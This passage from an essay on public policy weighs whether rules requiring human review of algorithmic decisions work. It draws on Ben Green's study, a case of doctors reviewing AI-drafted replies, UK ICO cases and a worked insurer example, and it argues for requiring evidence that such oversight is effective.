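Ben Green, of the University of Michigan School of Information, argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Green writes that the evidence suggests people cannot do the job these policies give them, because they often fail to notice or correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt a flawed algorithm. When it goes wrong, the blame can fall on the employee who approved the result instead of on those who chose the system.

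The doctors' failure to catch about two-thirds of the wrong drafts supports the first step. They had medical training, the patient's message and full authority to rewrite the reply, so requirements about training and authority would not have solved the problem. The ICO's recruitment cases support the second step, since employers cited their managers' clicks to show that people were deciding.

EPIC, an American privacy group, also criticises the scope of the ICO's guidance, fearing a "massive loophole" when a person acts solely on a machine's conclusion. The ICO's treatment of the red candidates closes part of this loophole, but only if somebody investigates what the managers did.

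One reply to Green is that people would be worse off without any human check. The UK's safeguards offer an alternative in which software decides and a person reconsiders the case if someone objects. But this helps only people who object. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 claims, 15 of the customers object, and every objection succeeds. The insurer corrects 15 errors. An employee who read all the refusals before they were sent and caught a third of the errors would correct 33. If the insurer did both, and the same share of the remaining customers objected, it would correct about 43 errors and leave about 57 people unpaid.

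Another reply is that these rules have purposes besides accuracy. A driver who has lost an account may want to explain what happened to someone who can understand an unusual reason and take responsibility for the result. This is a good argument for giving people someone to talk to, but a weaker one for having an employee approve hundreds of decisions a day without hearing from the people affected.

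The most promising reply is to require evidence that oversight works. Green makes a similar recommendation, that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight is effective, and submit both to public review before they start using the algorithm. Current laws require less. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no share of errors that people must catch. The California Privacy Protection Agency moved in the other direction and deleted language about evaluating the need for human involvement from its rules on risk assessments, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*.

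An insurer could run such a test by planting errors, as a hospital could in drafted replies. Setting the pass mark would be harder. An employee who catches a third of the errors, as the doctors did, can do more good than harm but still lets through two-thirds of the wrong refusals. A regulator would therefore have to decide both whether the employee helps and how many wrongly refused claims are acceptable.
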